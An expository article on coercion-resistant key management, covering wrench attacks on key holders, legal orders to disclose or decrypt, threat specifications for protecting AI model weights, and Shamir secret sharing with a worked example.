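# Coercion-resistant key management: protecting high-value secrets when key holders can be forced to disclose them

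## What changes when the key holder can be forced

Coercion-resistant key management is the design of systems for storing and using cryptographic keys, assuming that someone may force the people in charge of the keys to cooperate. It has to handle honest employees under threat as well as the thieves, accidents and dishonest staff that ordinary key management guards against. The subject matters to cryptocurrency custodians and to the companies that train the most capable AI models. A *key holder* is anyone who knows, carries or can operate a key or part of one. A *coercer* is anyone who forces a key holder to act, by violence, blackmail, detention or legal order.

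Suppose a company has one very valuable file and one engineer who can decrypt it. The company encrypts the file with a modern cipher and a 256-bit key, so a thief who copies it has no practical way to search the 2^256 possible keys. But the engineer can decrypt the file in a minute, and a longer key would not help him resist coercion. Since breaking the cipher is impractical, an attacker who wants the file badly enough will find the engineer at home and try to force him to decrypt it.

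Cryptographers jokingly call this rubber-hose cryptanalysis. Schneier, in *Rubber-Hose Cryptanalysis*, describes it as "beating the keys out of someone" and passes on a report that Turkish police may have done so to a suspect. Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2014) write in *Neuroscience meets cryptography* that such attacks are often the easiest way to defeat cryptography. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, but it is hard to dispute for a system like the one above, where an attacker only has to coerce one person to get the file.

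### Keys, devices and weights

An *encryption key* makes data unreadable to anyone without the matching decryption key. A *signing key* produces signatures that make other people's machines accept code, a file or a command as authorized. A thief may do great damage with a signing key even if it reveals no secrets directly. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI developers could protect their models from theft, cites hundreds of pieces of malware that used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft. It also cites an attack on Outlook in which the intruders used a cryptographic key to forge login tokens for dozens of organizations.

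Large systems usually encrypt in two layers. A *data key* encrypts the file, and a *wrapping key* encrypts the data key. The operator can then store the encrypted data key beside the file and concentrate on guarding the wrapping key. Distrust's *Quorum Key Management*, an open-source set of playbooks and tools for guarding a root secret, describes a similar arrangement for backups. A company encrypts the keys of its digital wallets to one public key and stores the results with several cloud providers, since only the matching private key can decrypt them. In both arrangements, a coercer who can force the use of that one guarded key can reach everything it protects.

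A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a device that stores keys and uses them internally without releasing them. Staff send it data and receive a result. A smart card is a small, portable version. If the company in the example buys an HSM, the engineer no longer knows the key, but he has a card or a PIN that makes the device use it.

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who had them would also need the model's architecture, but might infer it from the weights, and could then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND gives the reported cost of training GPT-4 as $78 million, and estimates that running such a model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, too much for anyone to memorize or dictate. Encrypting them makes their secrecy depend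 on a key that can be 64 hexadecimal characters long, short enough for a person to read out over the telephone.

Keys can protect a model's weights because the weights can be kept on a small number of guarded servers. The know-how behind the model cannot be confined this way because it is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). No arrangement of keys can stop a coercer from making a researcher explain a training technique.

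### A holder who will comply

The central assumption of coercion-resistant design is that at least one key holder will do whatever the coercer demands. Distrust makes a similar assumption, that at least one member of the team with access to production systems "is always compromised", by whatever means.

An employer has no decent way of finding out in advance which key holders would hold out, and a design that relies on resistance requires the holder to accept injury, or worse, on the employer's behalf. RAND points out that states can jail people, that even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten to stab him, and that both can go after friends and family. An adversary can also create leverage by persuading an employee to copy one supposedly harmless file, then threatening to report him for it unless he continues.

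Most security programmes are designed around a different kind of insider than the coerced key holder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding example. It is a draft standard for Security Level 5, RAND's highest level of protection for model weights, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background disclosure modelled on the US government's form, and staff at the upper levels are also interviewed about their character and reliability. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The federal guidance the draft builds on adds warning signs to watch for, such as lasting disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues.

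All of this looks for a disposition to betray, which a coerced holder does not have. He is loyal, passed his last screening honestly, and may have been threatened for the first time this morning. Legal deterrence is also weak against coercion, because the prospect of prosecution weighs little against a threat to one's children. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) lists coercing a participant and corrupting one as separate branches in its attack tree for a Bitcoin custody protocol (a diagram that breaks an attack down into alternative steps), and remarks that legal defences can deter malicious employees. Sometimes the coercion comes from law enforcement. *Keys in the Clouds* (2018), a design for storing credentials on a server, lists an operator under such pressure separately from a malicious employee.

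Vetting still has some value against coercion. The draft SL5 standard makes staff at the higher levels report foreign contacts and planned travel, which may reveal that a coercer is approaching. Monitoring may also catch an odd request from someone acting under a coercer's orders. But Thiergart and colleagues themselves call private-sector vetting "inherently limited" and require two people to authorize sensitive operations on the models or on the keys that protect them.

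Two-person control is an improvement, though designers usually adopt it with a single rogue employee in mind. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery in finance, notes that coercion of the responsible officers can satisfy a dual-control policy just as collusion can. The second person adds to the number of people the coercer has to reach, which Distrust calls the *wrench factor*. If any two of three holders can recover a key, the wrench factor is 2. The *bus factor*, the number of holders the organization can lose without losing the key, is 1.

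How often coercers will try is much less certain. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of adversary, from amateurs to leading states. But they were asked about the theft of know-how, and the broader group of human and organizational risks they rated so highly includes careless talk, so the rating does not estimate the use of force separately.

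### What a coercer can ask for

So far we have assumed that the coercer wants the key, but he may want something else. A defence that works against one demand can be useless against another.

**Compelled disclosure** means handing over a key, or what it protects, because one is forced to. The coercer can copy a disclosed key and keep using it after releasing the holder, until someone replaces it. Even then, the old key will decrypt any old ciphertext he has already collected. An HSM is a good defence against disclosure of the key itself, because the key holder never sees the key and so cannot reveal it.

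**Compelled use** means being forced to decrypt, sign or approve something without handing over the key. *Mission Impossible* (2021), a paper on securing master keys, makes a similar distinction between an attacker who extracts a key from a computer's memory and one who can only generate requests to use it. The second attacker is weaker against a system that handles a stream of small secrets, but he needs only one successful request to decrypt a single valuable file. The HSM will decrypt the file for a coerced engineer just as it would for a willing one, and once the coercer has the readable file he no longer needs the key. One signature can be enough too. Under the draft SL5 standard, the machines with direct access to protected weights run only signed code, so a coercer who obtains a signature on a hostile program has overcome much of the protection around the weights.

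A coercer may force the holder to **weaken the system** without handing over any existing key. The holder might open an account, switch off a log, or install altered firmware that helps the coercer later. He may only have to unlock a door. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access, who can plant a device that records passwords or keys when a legitimate user next logs in. The coercer may also pressure a supplier, since governments can require weakened products by law or by secret agreement. Splitting a key among five people achieves little if the programmer who wrote the software for reassembling it has been forced to leave a copy of the reassembled key where the coercer can get it.

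**Destroy or withhold the secret.** Some coercers want the owner to lose the secret or pay for its return, rather than to read it themselves. Defences against disclosure can help them. A saboteur can use a button that erases the key, or drill into a device that wipes itself in response. Splitting the key has a similar drawback. If any five of seven holders can recover it, a coercer who wants the key must reach five of them, but one who only wants to block its use has to keep just three away.

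Security engineers usually talk about confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the draft SL5 standard lists all three as its objectives. Forced disclosure and forced decryption attack confidentiality. Forced signatures and sabotaged software attack integrity, often as a step towards obtaining the weights, and destruction attacks availability. A company's claim that its keys are "coercion-resistant" is therefore vague unless the company specifies which of these demands it means.

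### Making compliance impossible, and making that known

Designers have four broad responses:

- Split the key, or the authority to use it, so that no one person can comply.
- Erase the key, so that nobody can comply any longer. Some messaging systems already do this on a small scale: they discard each session's key when the session ends, after which, as *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2014) puts it, "no amount of coercion" can make the recorded traffic readable.
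- Build a device that destroys the key when it detects an attack, before the attacker can reach it.
- Let the holder appear to comply. *Ask for Alice* (2023), a paper on covert distress signals, describes the usual method, a second password that the holder enters under duress and that silently raises an alarm.

Key splitting, key erasure and self-destroying hardware all work by making the holder unable to hand over the key. This protects the secret even if the coercer does not know about it, but it protects the holder only if the coercer believes that the holder cannot comply.

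A coercer's decision to make an attempt depends on whether he believes the holder can deliver the secret, even if he is wrong. As a rough calculation, suppose that success is worth *V* to him and that his expected loss from the attempt, including the risk of arrest, is *C*. He puts the probability that the holder can deliver at *p*, and he expects anyone who can deliver to give in. The attempt then looks worthwhile to him whenever *pV* > *C*. The more valuable the secret, the more certain he must be that the holder can't deliver before he stays away. If *V* is a hundred times *C*, he will go ahead unless he is at least 99 per cent certain.

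Once coercion has begun, it is too late to convince the coercer that the key holder cannot comply. A holder who could comply would also say "I can't", so the coercer learns almost nothing from hearing it and has good reason to continue. The evidence must be public and checkable before he chooses a victim. Outsiders can inspect a published rule that any recovery takes three people, but it is hard to show that a deleted key has no surviving backup. With self-destroying hardware, a coercer who does not know about the mechanism may trigger it and then try to force the staff to restore a key that no longer exists.

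A coercer who believes his captive cannot comply may also go after other people. *What's your rubberhose cryptanalysis (torture) defense plan?*, a blog post from the training firm Destination Certification, imagines a captive who has divided a key among his co-conspirators. The villain rounds them all up, everyone suffers, and he gets the secret anyway. The post concedes that splitting can work when the adversary cannot gather the other holders. So the coercer has to believe both that his captive cannot comply alone and that he cannot assemble enough people who together can.

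The best evidence that knowing staff cannot comply deters robbers comes from pharmacies. Many keep narcotics in time-delay safes, which staff cannot open on demand. CVS Health's *preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* says that nobody can override the delay and that prominent signs announce it. The Ontario Pharmacists Association's *Time delay Safes in Community Pharmacies* (2023) reports that robberies fell by 76 per cent at 1,400 Walgreens stores and by 70 per cent at CVS stores in Indianapolis. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, the province's regulator, attributes a 94 per cent fall in British Columbia to rules on such safes. These are falls over time, reported by companies and professional bodies that favour the safes, and other changes may have contributed, but the falls are large and recur in different places.

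The details fit the argument about belief. A detective quoted by the Alberta College of Pharmacy expects the full effect once the safes are universal and the public knows it. According to Pharmacy Connection, the magazine of Ontario's regulator, the police said that the scheme could only work if every pharmacy took part, and the rules require a sign as well as a safe. A sign by itself is probably not enough, since the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that deterrent signs alone have had little effect on crime in other settings. A safe that staff leave open for convenience is not enough either. The detective found this at several pharmacies and told the Alberta College of Pharmacy that such a safe is just a cupboard. In key management, the equivalent of the open safe is an emergency override. If a coercer knows or even suspects that one exists, *p* goes back up.

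Some pharmacists feared that a robber facing a safe he could not open would turn violent. Police in Edmonton told the Ontario Pharmacists Association that they had seen no link between such safes and violence, and the Alberta detective says that most robbers give up and leave. This is only partly reassuring for key holders, because a robber wants to leave within minutes, whereas a government that has detained an engineer can wait for months and may think it worth the time to test his story.

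Feigned compliance works only if the coercer believes that the holder can deliver the secret and has just done so. This can conflict with defenses that rely on the coercer believing that the holder can't deliver it. If a company has convinced outsiders that no single employee can open its vault, a coercer has good reason to distrust an employee who seems to open it alone.

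## Deciding which kinds of compulsion to withstand

No arrangement of keys withstands every coercer. A defence that defeats a gang with one night to force an engineer to cooperate may only delay a government with a year. Designers therefore have to write down what they assume the coercer can do before they choose any mechanism. This document, called a *threat specification*, puts limits and numbers on the coercer's powers so that someone can later check the finished system against them.

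A useful specification answers at least these questions:

- How many key holders can the coercer reach before anyone notices? Suppose he has *m* teams, each team needs *h* hours to find a holder and make him comply, and the employer raises the alarm after *D* hours. He then reaches roughly *m* × *D*/*h* holders, rounding *D*/*h* down. Two teams that need six hours each will reach four people in twelve hours. If the holders have to check in every six hours, the same teams reach two.
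- How long can he keep up the pressure? A kidnapper has to finish before the police find him. A court or a security service can wait for months.
- In which countries can he act? The answer has to cover where the holders live and travel, and where their relatives live.
- Does he watch the holder act? A coercer who stands behind the holder and knows the system will notice a wrong password or an odd menu. One who gives orders by telephone may not.
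- Does he already have the ciphertext? If he does, he needs only the key, and replacing the key afterwards will not help. If he does not, he also has to get into the company's systems and carry the data away, which gives the company more chances to stop him.

The designers should also record which demand they expect (disclosure, use, sabotage or destruction) and how much the coercer knows about the design. The safest assumption is that he knows all of it, since the people he coerces can tell him.

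### Violence

The largest body of evidence on violence against key holders comes from cryptocurrency, where one person often holds a key that controls a lot of money. People in the industry call a physical assault on an owner a *wrench attack*, after a webcomic in which two characters discuss using a $5 wrench to get information.

*Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues, 2024) is the first comprehensive study of these crimes. The researchers interviewed ten victims and experts, who described 11 attacks. They found no reports in about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, and three victims' accounts in 45 million posts on Bitcointalk, the largest cryptocurrency forum. Most of their data came from 146 news articles from December 2014 to October 2023, which they collected starting from a list kept by the security specialist Jameson Lopp. The articles covered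 147 incidents, of which 105 met their definition of a wrench attack: someone physically targets an owner and uses force, or the threat of it, to take the cryptocurrency.

Of the 105 cases, 38 were burglaries, 24 were kidnappings, 23 were robberies and six were murders. Groups carried out most of the attacks. The attackers succeeded in 70 cases and failed in 29, and the articles did not give the outcome of the other six.

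The attackers' demands matter most for key management. In 66 cases they wanted the victim to transfer cryptocurrency, which is compelled use. In 30 they wanted the means of access, such as a private key or the device that stores it. Hardware that hides the key from its owner would not have helped in the 66 transfer cases. Some attacks failed because the wallet was empty, the victim handed over false credentials or the victim refused. In two others the victim started the transfer but had it stopped, because the exchange held transactions for 24 hours. Ordekian and colleagues found no sign that experience or security awareness protected people from becoming victims.

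The attacks have since become more frequent. CertiK, a blockchain security firm, counted 72 documented attacks in 2025, 75 per cent more than in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Its *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* puts confirmed losses above $40.9 million and lists kidnapping as the main method. The firm verified 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, 33 of them in France, according to The Block's *Crypto 'wrench attacks' persist as total climbs to 52* (2026). Home invasions rose from one in the first half of 2025 to 20 in the same period of 2026, so guarding key holders only at the office leaves them exposed at home.

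The totals depend heavily on who compiles them. CertiK's growth rate implies about 41 attacks in 2024, but The Week's *'Wrench attacks' are targeting wealthy crypto moguls* gives 24. Both sources show a rise, but neither gives a reliable count.

In one such attack, in January 2025, kidnappers took David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, and his partner from their home in central France and held them separately. They demanded a ransom from another Ledger co-founder, €10 million according to Cyber Security News, and cut off one of Balland's fingers to press the demand, an injury that Fortune (2025) also reports. Police freed Balland after about a day and found his partner the following day in the boot of a car. Part of the ransom had been paid by then, and the authorities froze most of it.

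Balland had left Ledger years earlier, but the kidnappers did not need him to know any key, because they used him to put pressure on somebody who could pay. Requiring three people to approve every payment would not have prevented this, since a colleague watching a friend suffer may try to persuade the other two to approve. Investigators can sometimes freeze stolen cryptocurrency, as happened with this ransom, but nobody can recall a secret once it has been copied.

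In another French case, three men tortured a 74-year-old for 16 hours to get $3.5 million in cryptocurrency from his son. Fortune reports that they gave up when they discovered that the son was not a cryptocurrency trader. Coercion may therefore continue for many hours before the coercer learns that the victim cannot deliver what he wants.

Press counts miss many attacks, and some kinds more than others. Of the 11 attacks described in the interviews, victims had reported only two to the police. Some feared that reporting an attack would identify them as cryptocurrency owners and invite another. Blackmail and verbal abuse made up six of the interview incidents but only three of the 105 press incidents. The victim knew the offender in five of the interview incidents and 11 of the press incidents. Ten interviews, half with people recruited through an academic security conference, are far too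 few to correct the press figures. Still, journalists plausibly hear about kidnappings but rarely about quiet pressure from an acquaintance, which is probably the better model for coercing an employee.

The attack rate among cryptocurrency owners is also a poor guide to the risk for staff at an AI laboratory. A cryptocurrency owner can usually hand over the money alone and within minutes, and the thief can then spend it. A laboratory engineer has to release terabytes of data through the employer's systems, and the thief then needs computers to run the model or a buyer who has them. This should put off ordinary criminals. But attackers seem to respond to how much they stand to gain. Ordekian and colleagues, whose data end in October 2023, counted the most attacks (25) in 2021, when Bitcoin reached a then-record price. A frontier model may be worth far more to a state than any private wallet.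 The study also excludes insider threats by definition. Its closest parallels to an attack on a laboratory are three cases in which robbers broke into cryptocurrency firms and assaulted employees.

The evidence is therefore more useful for describing violent coercers than for estimating how often they will attack. They are likely to be a group of strangers who attack the key holder at home. They may hold a relative hostage, and they will more often demand that the key holder perform an action than hand over a key.

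### Blackmail and pressure from states

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists five ways to get at model weights through people. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and asked security experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with each method. The table gives these likelihood ratings, with RAND's two categories of armed attack for comparison.

| Method | Amateur | Lone professional | Crime syndicate or insider | Major state agency, standard operation | Top state, top-priority operation |
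|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Leverage over the organization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access approved by the organization | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means an attack has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, a 4 means 60 to 80 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. The target is an average technology company with ordinary security, and an attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if more steps remain. In this scheme, a crime syndicate has about ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million, and a standard state operation has about 100 people, a year and $10 million.

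Extortion rises from the lowest rating to the second highest when the attacker has a syndicate's resources, while an armed break-in by the same syndicate keeps the lowest rating. On these estimates, threatening an employee is far easier than storming the building. However, the ratings are rounded summaries of opinion, and RAND reports that its experts' answers on human intelligence varied widely. Terrorizing someone evidently takes little expertise, since one of the suspects in a French wrench attack was 16 at the time, according to Fortune. Amateurs therefore probably score low because they would not know what to make a frightened engineer do.

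States can threaten people the employer cannot protect. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families, and reports that China has intimidated and coerced exiles around the world. A key holder who lives safely in California may have parents within reach of a security service elsewhere. The coercer may also hide whom he works for. RAND notes that an adversary can pose as anyone and can tailor the story to the employee's convictions, for instance by telling someone who wants AI development to slow down that his help will slow it. Staff who have been asked to report approaches by foreign governments will therefore not report one that seems to come from an activist or a petty criminal.

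Other methods bypass the key holders. An investor can gain financial or legal leverage over a company and later use it to force the company to grant access. RAND's example is the US Justice Department's accusation that Huawei used legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets. If a key is divided among employees, but the chief executive can tell any three of them to approve a decryption and expect them to obey, a coercer has to compel only the chief executive.

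In their study of protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add seduction and former employees to the list of routes. Former employees are a risk for keys too, because if an engineer leaves the company with a key share that still works, a coercer can force him to surrender it, and nobody at the office will notice that he is missing.

A government can also use force openly. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers into data centres across the country, where they held resisting employees at gunpoint. On a smaller scale, US border officers detained Sidd Bikkannavar, an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, on his return from Chile and pressured him into letting them search his NASA-issued phone. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret, but it warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect themselves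 in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

### Orders to produce, decrypt or redesign

A court can serve orders on every key holder in its territory at once and can openly punish refusal. It may demand a key (compelled disclosure), the readable version of particular data (compelled use), or a change to the system (forced weakening).

Britain has a specific law on compelled key disclosure, section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. It lets the authorities serve a disclosure notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key to protected information. The recipient can normally hand over either the key or the readable information. To insist on the key itself, the authorities need a special direction and must show special circumstances and proportionality. Anyone who knowingly fails to comply faces up to two years in prison, or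 up to five in cases involving national security or child indecency. A notice can also require secrecy, and telling others about it then carries up to five years in prison.

The Act exempts keys that their owners intend only for electronic signatures and have used for nothing else, which is a good legal reason to keep signing and decryption keys separate. The law presumes that a person who once had a key still has it, unless he produces enough evidence to put the matter in doubt. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he has it. A witnessed record of erasure could therefore keep an engineer who no longer has a key out of prison. Someone who has lost a key must still disclose information that would help recover it, which could include the names of colleagues who hold the other shares.

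The United States has no general equivalent, and its courts disagree about whether they can make a suspect decrypt a device. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, and unlocking a device can amount to testimony that the suspect knows the password. Under the Supreme Court's "foregone conclusion" doctrine, which dates from *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the protection does not apply when the government already knows what the act would reveal. Courts differ on whether the government only has to know that the suspect has the password, a test it will often meet, or must already know which files are on the device, a test it will often fail.

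The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois have allowed compelled decryption in some circumstances, while those of Pennsylvania and Indiana have refused it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the New Jersey case in 2021, leaving the split unresolved. Federal appeals courts have also disagreed about forced fingerprint unlocking.

This argument helps company staff much less than it helps individual suspects. Corporations have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that they would incriminate him. An engineer who holds his employer's key should expect the same ruling. Even an individual with a better argument can be jailed for refusing. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer, spent about four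 years in jail for contempt after he failed to decrypt two hard drives, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the relevant statute limited his confinement to 18 months.

The best-known American order to disclose a key was directed at Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013 the FBI wanted data on one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, and obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected the traffic of all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users. The owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the target's data himself, but the government refused. He then delivered the keys as an 11-page printout in type too small to read. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. After two days Levison handed one over and shut down the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his legal objections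 in time.

The order for the keys put every customer at risk, whereas an order to decrypt one customer's mail would have exposed only that customer. A hardware security module would have kept Levison from handing over the keys, although a court could still have ordered him to use them. A designer who expects such orders should therefore make it possible to decrypt one item without releasing a key that opens the rest.

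Orders to redesign go further, because they require the recipient to create a new ability. In 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. The phone would run the new software only if Apple signed it, so the order was in effect a demand for a signature. Apple resisted, and the government withdrew after finding another way into the phone, leaving the legal question open.

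Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 explicitly provides for such demands. The government can serve a *technical capability notice*, which may require a communications company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. Recipients may not disclose the notice without permission. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts users' cloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new notice limited to British users. Because of the secrecy rule, outsiders have to infer the status of such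 an order largely from which features a company still offers.

The Act is written for communications services and does not easily fit a vault holding a developer's own model weights. But the Apple case shows that if a company cannot decrypt data, a government may tell it to develop the ability to do so.

### When destroying a key becomes a crime

Erasing a key is usually legal if the owner does it routinely and nobody has a claim on the data. It becomes risky once the owner can foresee an investigation, a lawsuit or an order. The legal consequences depend mostly on timing and intent.

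*Contempt* is disobedience to a court. A company that erases a key after being ordered to produce it has plainly disobeyed. If it erased the key the year before the order, it has a real defence, since courts do not generally use civil contempt to force someone to do the impossible, but it will need evidence that it cannot produce the key. Judges tend to be unsympathetic to people who made themselves unable to comply in order to escape the order.

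*Obstruction* can occur before the offender has received any order. Under a US federal statute, section 1519 of title 18, destroying a record or object with intent to impede a federal investigation, or in contemplation of one, carries up to 20 years in prison. English law has the broader offence of perverting the course of justice. In civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence starts when a party can reasonably foresee litigation.

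An automatic mechanism does not settle the question of intent. If a company installs a device that wipes the company's keys when someone opens its case, and police with a warrant open it, the company can say that it installed the device years ago against burglars. It is in a much better position than if it had pressed an erase button as the police arrived, but that position is weaker if the managers knew that the search was coming and said nothing.

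Courts can also order a company to stop erasing data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A court could suspend a key-erasure schedule in the same way. A switch that lets the company's lawyers suspend erasure would allow it to comply, but a coercer could also preserve the key by forcing someone to operate the switch. A safer switch would require several people to agree, leave a permanent record, and preserve only the keys that the order covers.

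### Should a design defeat a lawful order?

There is a strong case against building a system that can withstand legal orders. Courts depend on being able to obtain evidence, and a company that deliberately makes this impossible has exempted itself from a rule that binds everyone else. The company may also be the suspect. If an AI developer conceals a dangerous model from its regulator, investigators may need to examine the weights, and a system that no order can open would prevent them from doing so. Engineers who decide which governments deserve obedience are also making a political choice that nobody elected them to make.

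The opposing case rests on the fact that a key-management system can verify that three holders have approved, but cannot detect whether they are obeying a fair court, a corrupt one or a man with a gun. Ordekian and colleagues record five cases in which corrupt police used their office to extort cryptocurrency, some by taking victims to police stations and confronting them with fabricated reports. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers argue that building in access for governments makes systems more complex and creates concentrated targets for other attackers. A company that operates in several countries must also expect contradictory orders, each lawful where it was issued.

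Both arguments are sound, but the second is strongest against access that an individual holder can provide quickly and in secret, while the first is strongest against a system that the company as a whole cannot open, even after a public hearing in its own country. A design can prevent secret access through individual holders and still let the company open the system after such a hearing. It can make each holder unable to comply alone and send every legal demand to the company's lawyers and board, who can contest it and, if they lose, assemble the people needed to carry it out. This makes individual holders safer, because an official who wants the data has no reason to pressure any one of them.

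Under this compromise, a bad government can use the same channel as a good one, so the design will not stop the company's home state if it turns abusive. Some owners will find this unacceptable. For example, a group that protects the names of dissidents may reasonably prefer to lose its data, and can choose to erase it before any legal duty applies. A frontier AI developer has a weaker claim to that freedom because it has a known address, large commercial interests and a product that a state may have good reason to inspect. It is more sensible for such a company to aim to withstand secret, foreign and personal compulsion, and to accept that it will obey a final order from its own courts.

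### A specimen threat specification

The following is an example threat specification for a hypothetical developer whose nine key holders, most of them in the United States and some in Britain, together control the keys to one encrypted model. The numbers of holders are illustrative assumptions, and a real company would set its own.

| | Kidnappers | Foreign intelligence service | Court in the company's home country |
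|---|---|---|---|
| Holders reached before the alarm | 2, and their families | 3, and any former holders | Every holder in the country |
| Duration | 24 hours | One year | 18 months or longer |
| Where | Holders' homes | Wherever holders travel or have relatives | The home country |
| Watches the holder act | Yes, in person | Sometimes, remotely | Rarely, but experts check the result |
| Has the ciphertext | No | Yes, a complete copy | Can seize it |
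| Likely demand | Decrypt, or hand over the key | Decrypt, sign hostile code or install a weakness | Produce the key, decrypt or redesign |
| Required outcome | No key, decryption or signature | No key, decryption or signature; another person detects any attempted sabotage | The company can comply through its board, but no holder can comply alone |

The kidnappers get 24 hours to allow for a case somewhat longer than the 16-hour torture in France. The intelligence service gets a year because RAND gives a standard state operation that long, and it gets a copy of the ciphertext because it may have stolen one before approaching anyone. The court gets 18 months or longer because Rawls was finally released under an 18-month limit, but other kinds of contempt have no such limit.

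The specification needs a few rules that do not fit in the table. A senior manager's instruction is not enough authorization by itself, because someone may be coercing the manager. Legal demands from other countries go to the company's lawyers, and a holder who receives one personally should be able to show that he cannot comply. The company reviews the numbers whenever a holder leaves, moves abroad or gains relatives whom a hostile state could reach.

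It should also state what the developer has decided not to resist. Here, the developer does not claim to keep the model available if soldiers occupy the building, or to keep it secret if a coercer reaches four holders at once. The first exclusion covers a loss that any private company would find hard to prevent. The second sets a limit on how many holders the coercer is assumed to reach at once, which the designers can use to decide how many people must cooperate to open the vault.

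## Splitting the key and choosing the number of holders

A threat specification gives the number of key holders a coercer can reach. If recovering the key takes more holders than that, the coercer fails even if everyone he reaches cooperates. *Secret sharing* makes this possible by turning one secret into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *t* of them can recover the secret but fewer than *t* cannot. This is called a *t*-of-*n* threshold.

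Simply cutting the key into pieces does not achieve this. Suppose a company cuts a 256-bit key into four 64-bit pieces and gives them to four people. A coercer who forces three of them to hand over their pieces has only 64 bits left to guess, which a rich attacker can find by brute force. The company also loses the key if any piece is lost.

### How Shamir's scheme works

Physical locks can enforce a threshold, but clumsily. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For each group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but any of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

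Shamir's scheme, published in 1979, uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. The *dealer*, the person or machine that splits the secret, picks a random polynomial whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret and gives each holder one other point on it. Any *t* holders can reconstruct the polynomial and recover the secret.

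The arithmetic is modular, which means that numbers wrap round as on a clock. Take a 2-of-3 split of the secret 11, modulo 17, so that 16 is followed by 0. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and uses the line *f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x*:

- Holder 1 gets *f*(1) = 16.
- Holder 2 gets *f*(2) = 21, which wraps round to 4.
- Holder 3 gets *f*(3) = 26, which wraps round to 9.

Holders 1 and 2 can recover the secret together. The slope between their points is 4 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's value gives the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. Holders 1 and 3 can recover it too. Their values differ by 9 − 16 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. Their points are two steps apart, so the slope is again 5 and the secret is again 11.

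Now suppose a coercer has only holder 1's share, so he knows that the secret plus the slope equals 16. If the secret is 0, the slope is 16; if the secret is 1, the slope is 15; and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, every secret is still as likely as it was before, and extra computing power does not help the coercer. In a larger scheme, a coercer with any *t* − 1 shares likewise learns nothing about the secret.

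To split a 256-bit key, the dealer either uses a prime larger than any possible key or divides the key into short blocks and splits each one separately. A share doesn't have to be longer than the key, so it fits on a smart card or a slip of paper.

Shamir also suggests giving important people more than one share. In his example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one. This is convenient, but a coercer can get all three shares from the president alone, so the wrench factor is 1. When one person can hold several shares, the wrench factor is the smallest number of people who together hold at least *t* shares.

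The scheme has no built-in protection against false shares. If holder 2 gives 5 instead of 4, he and holder 1 will compute a slope of 6 and a secret of 10, with no sign of an error. Bellare and Rogaway (2007), in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, distinguish schemes that handle only missing shares from *robust* schemes, which also handle false ones. Spare shares help to expose false ones. With a threshold of two, four shares are enough to identify one false share, because the three true points lie on one line.

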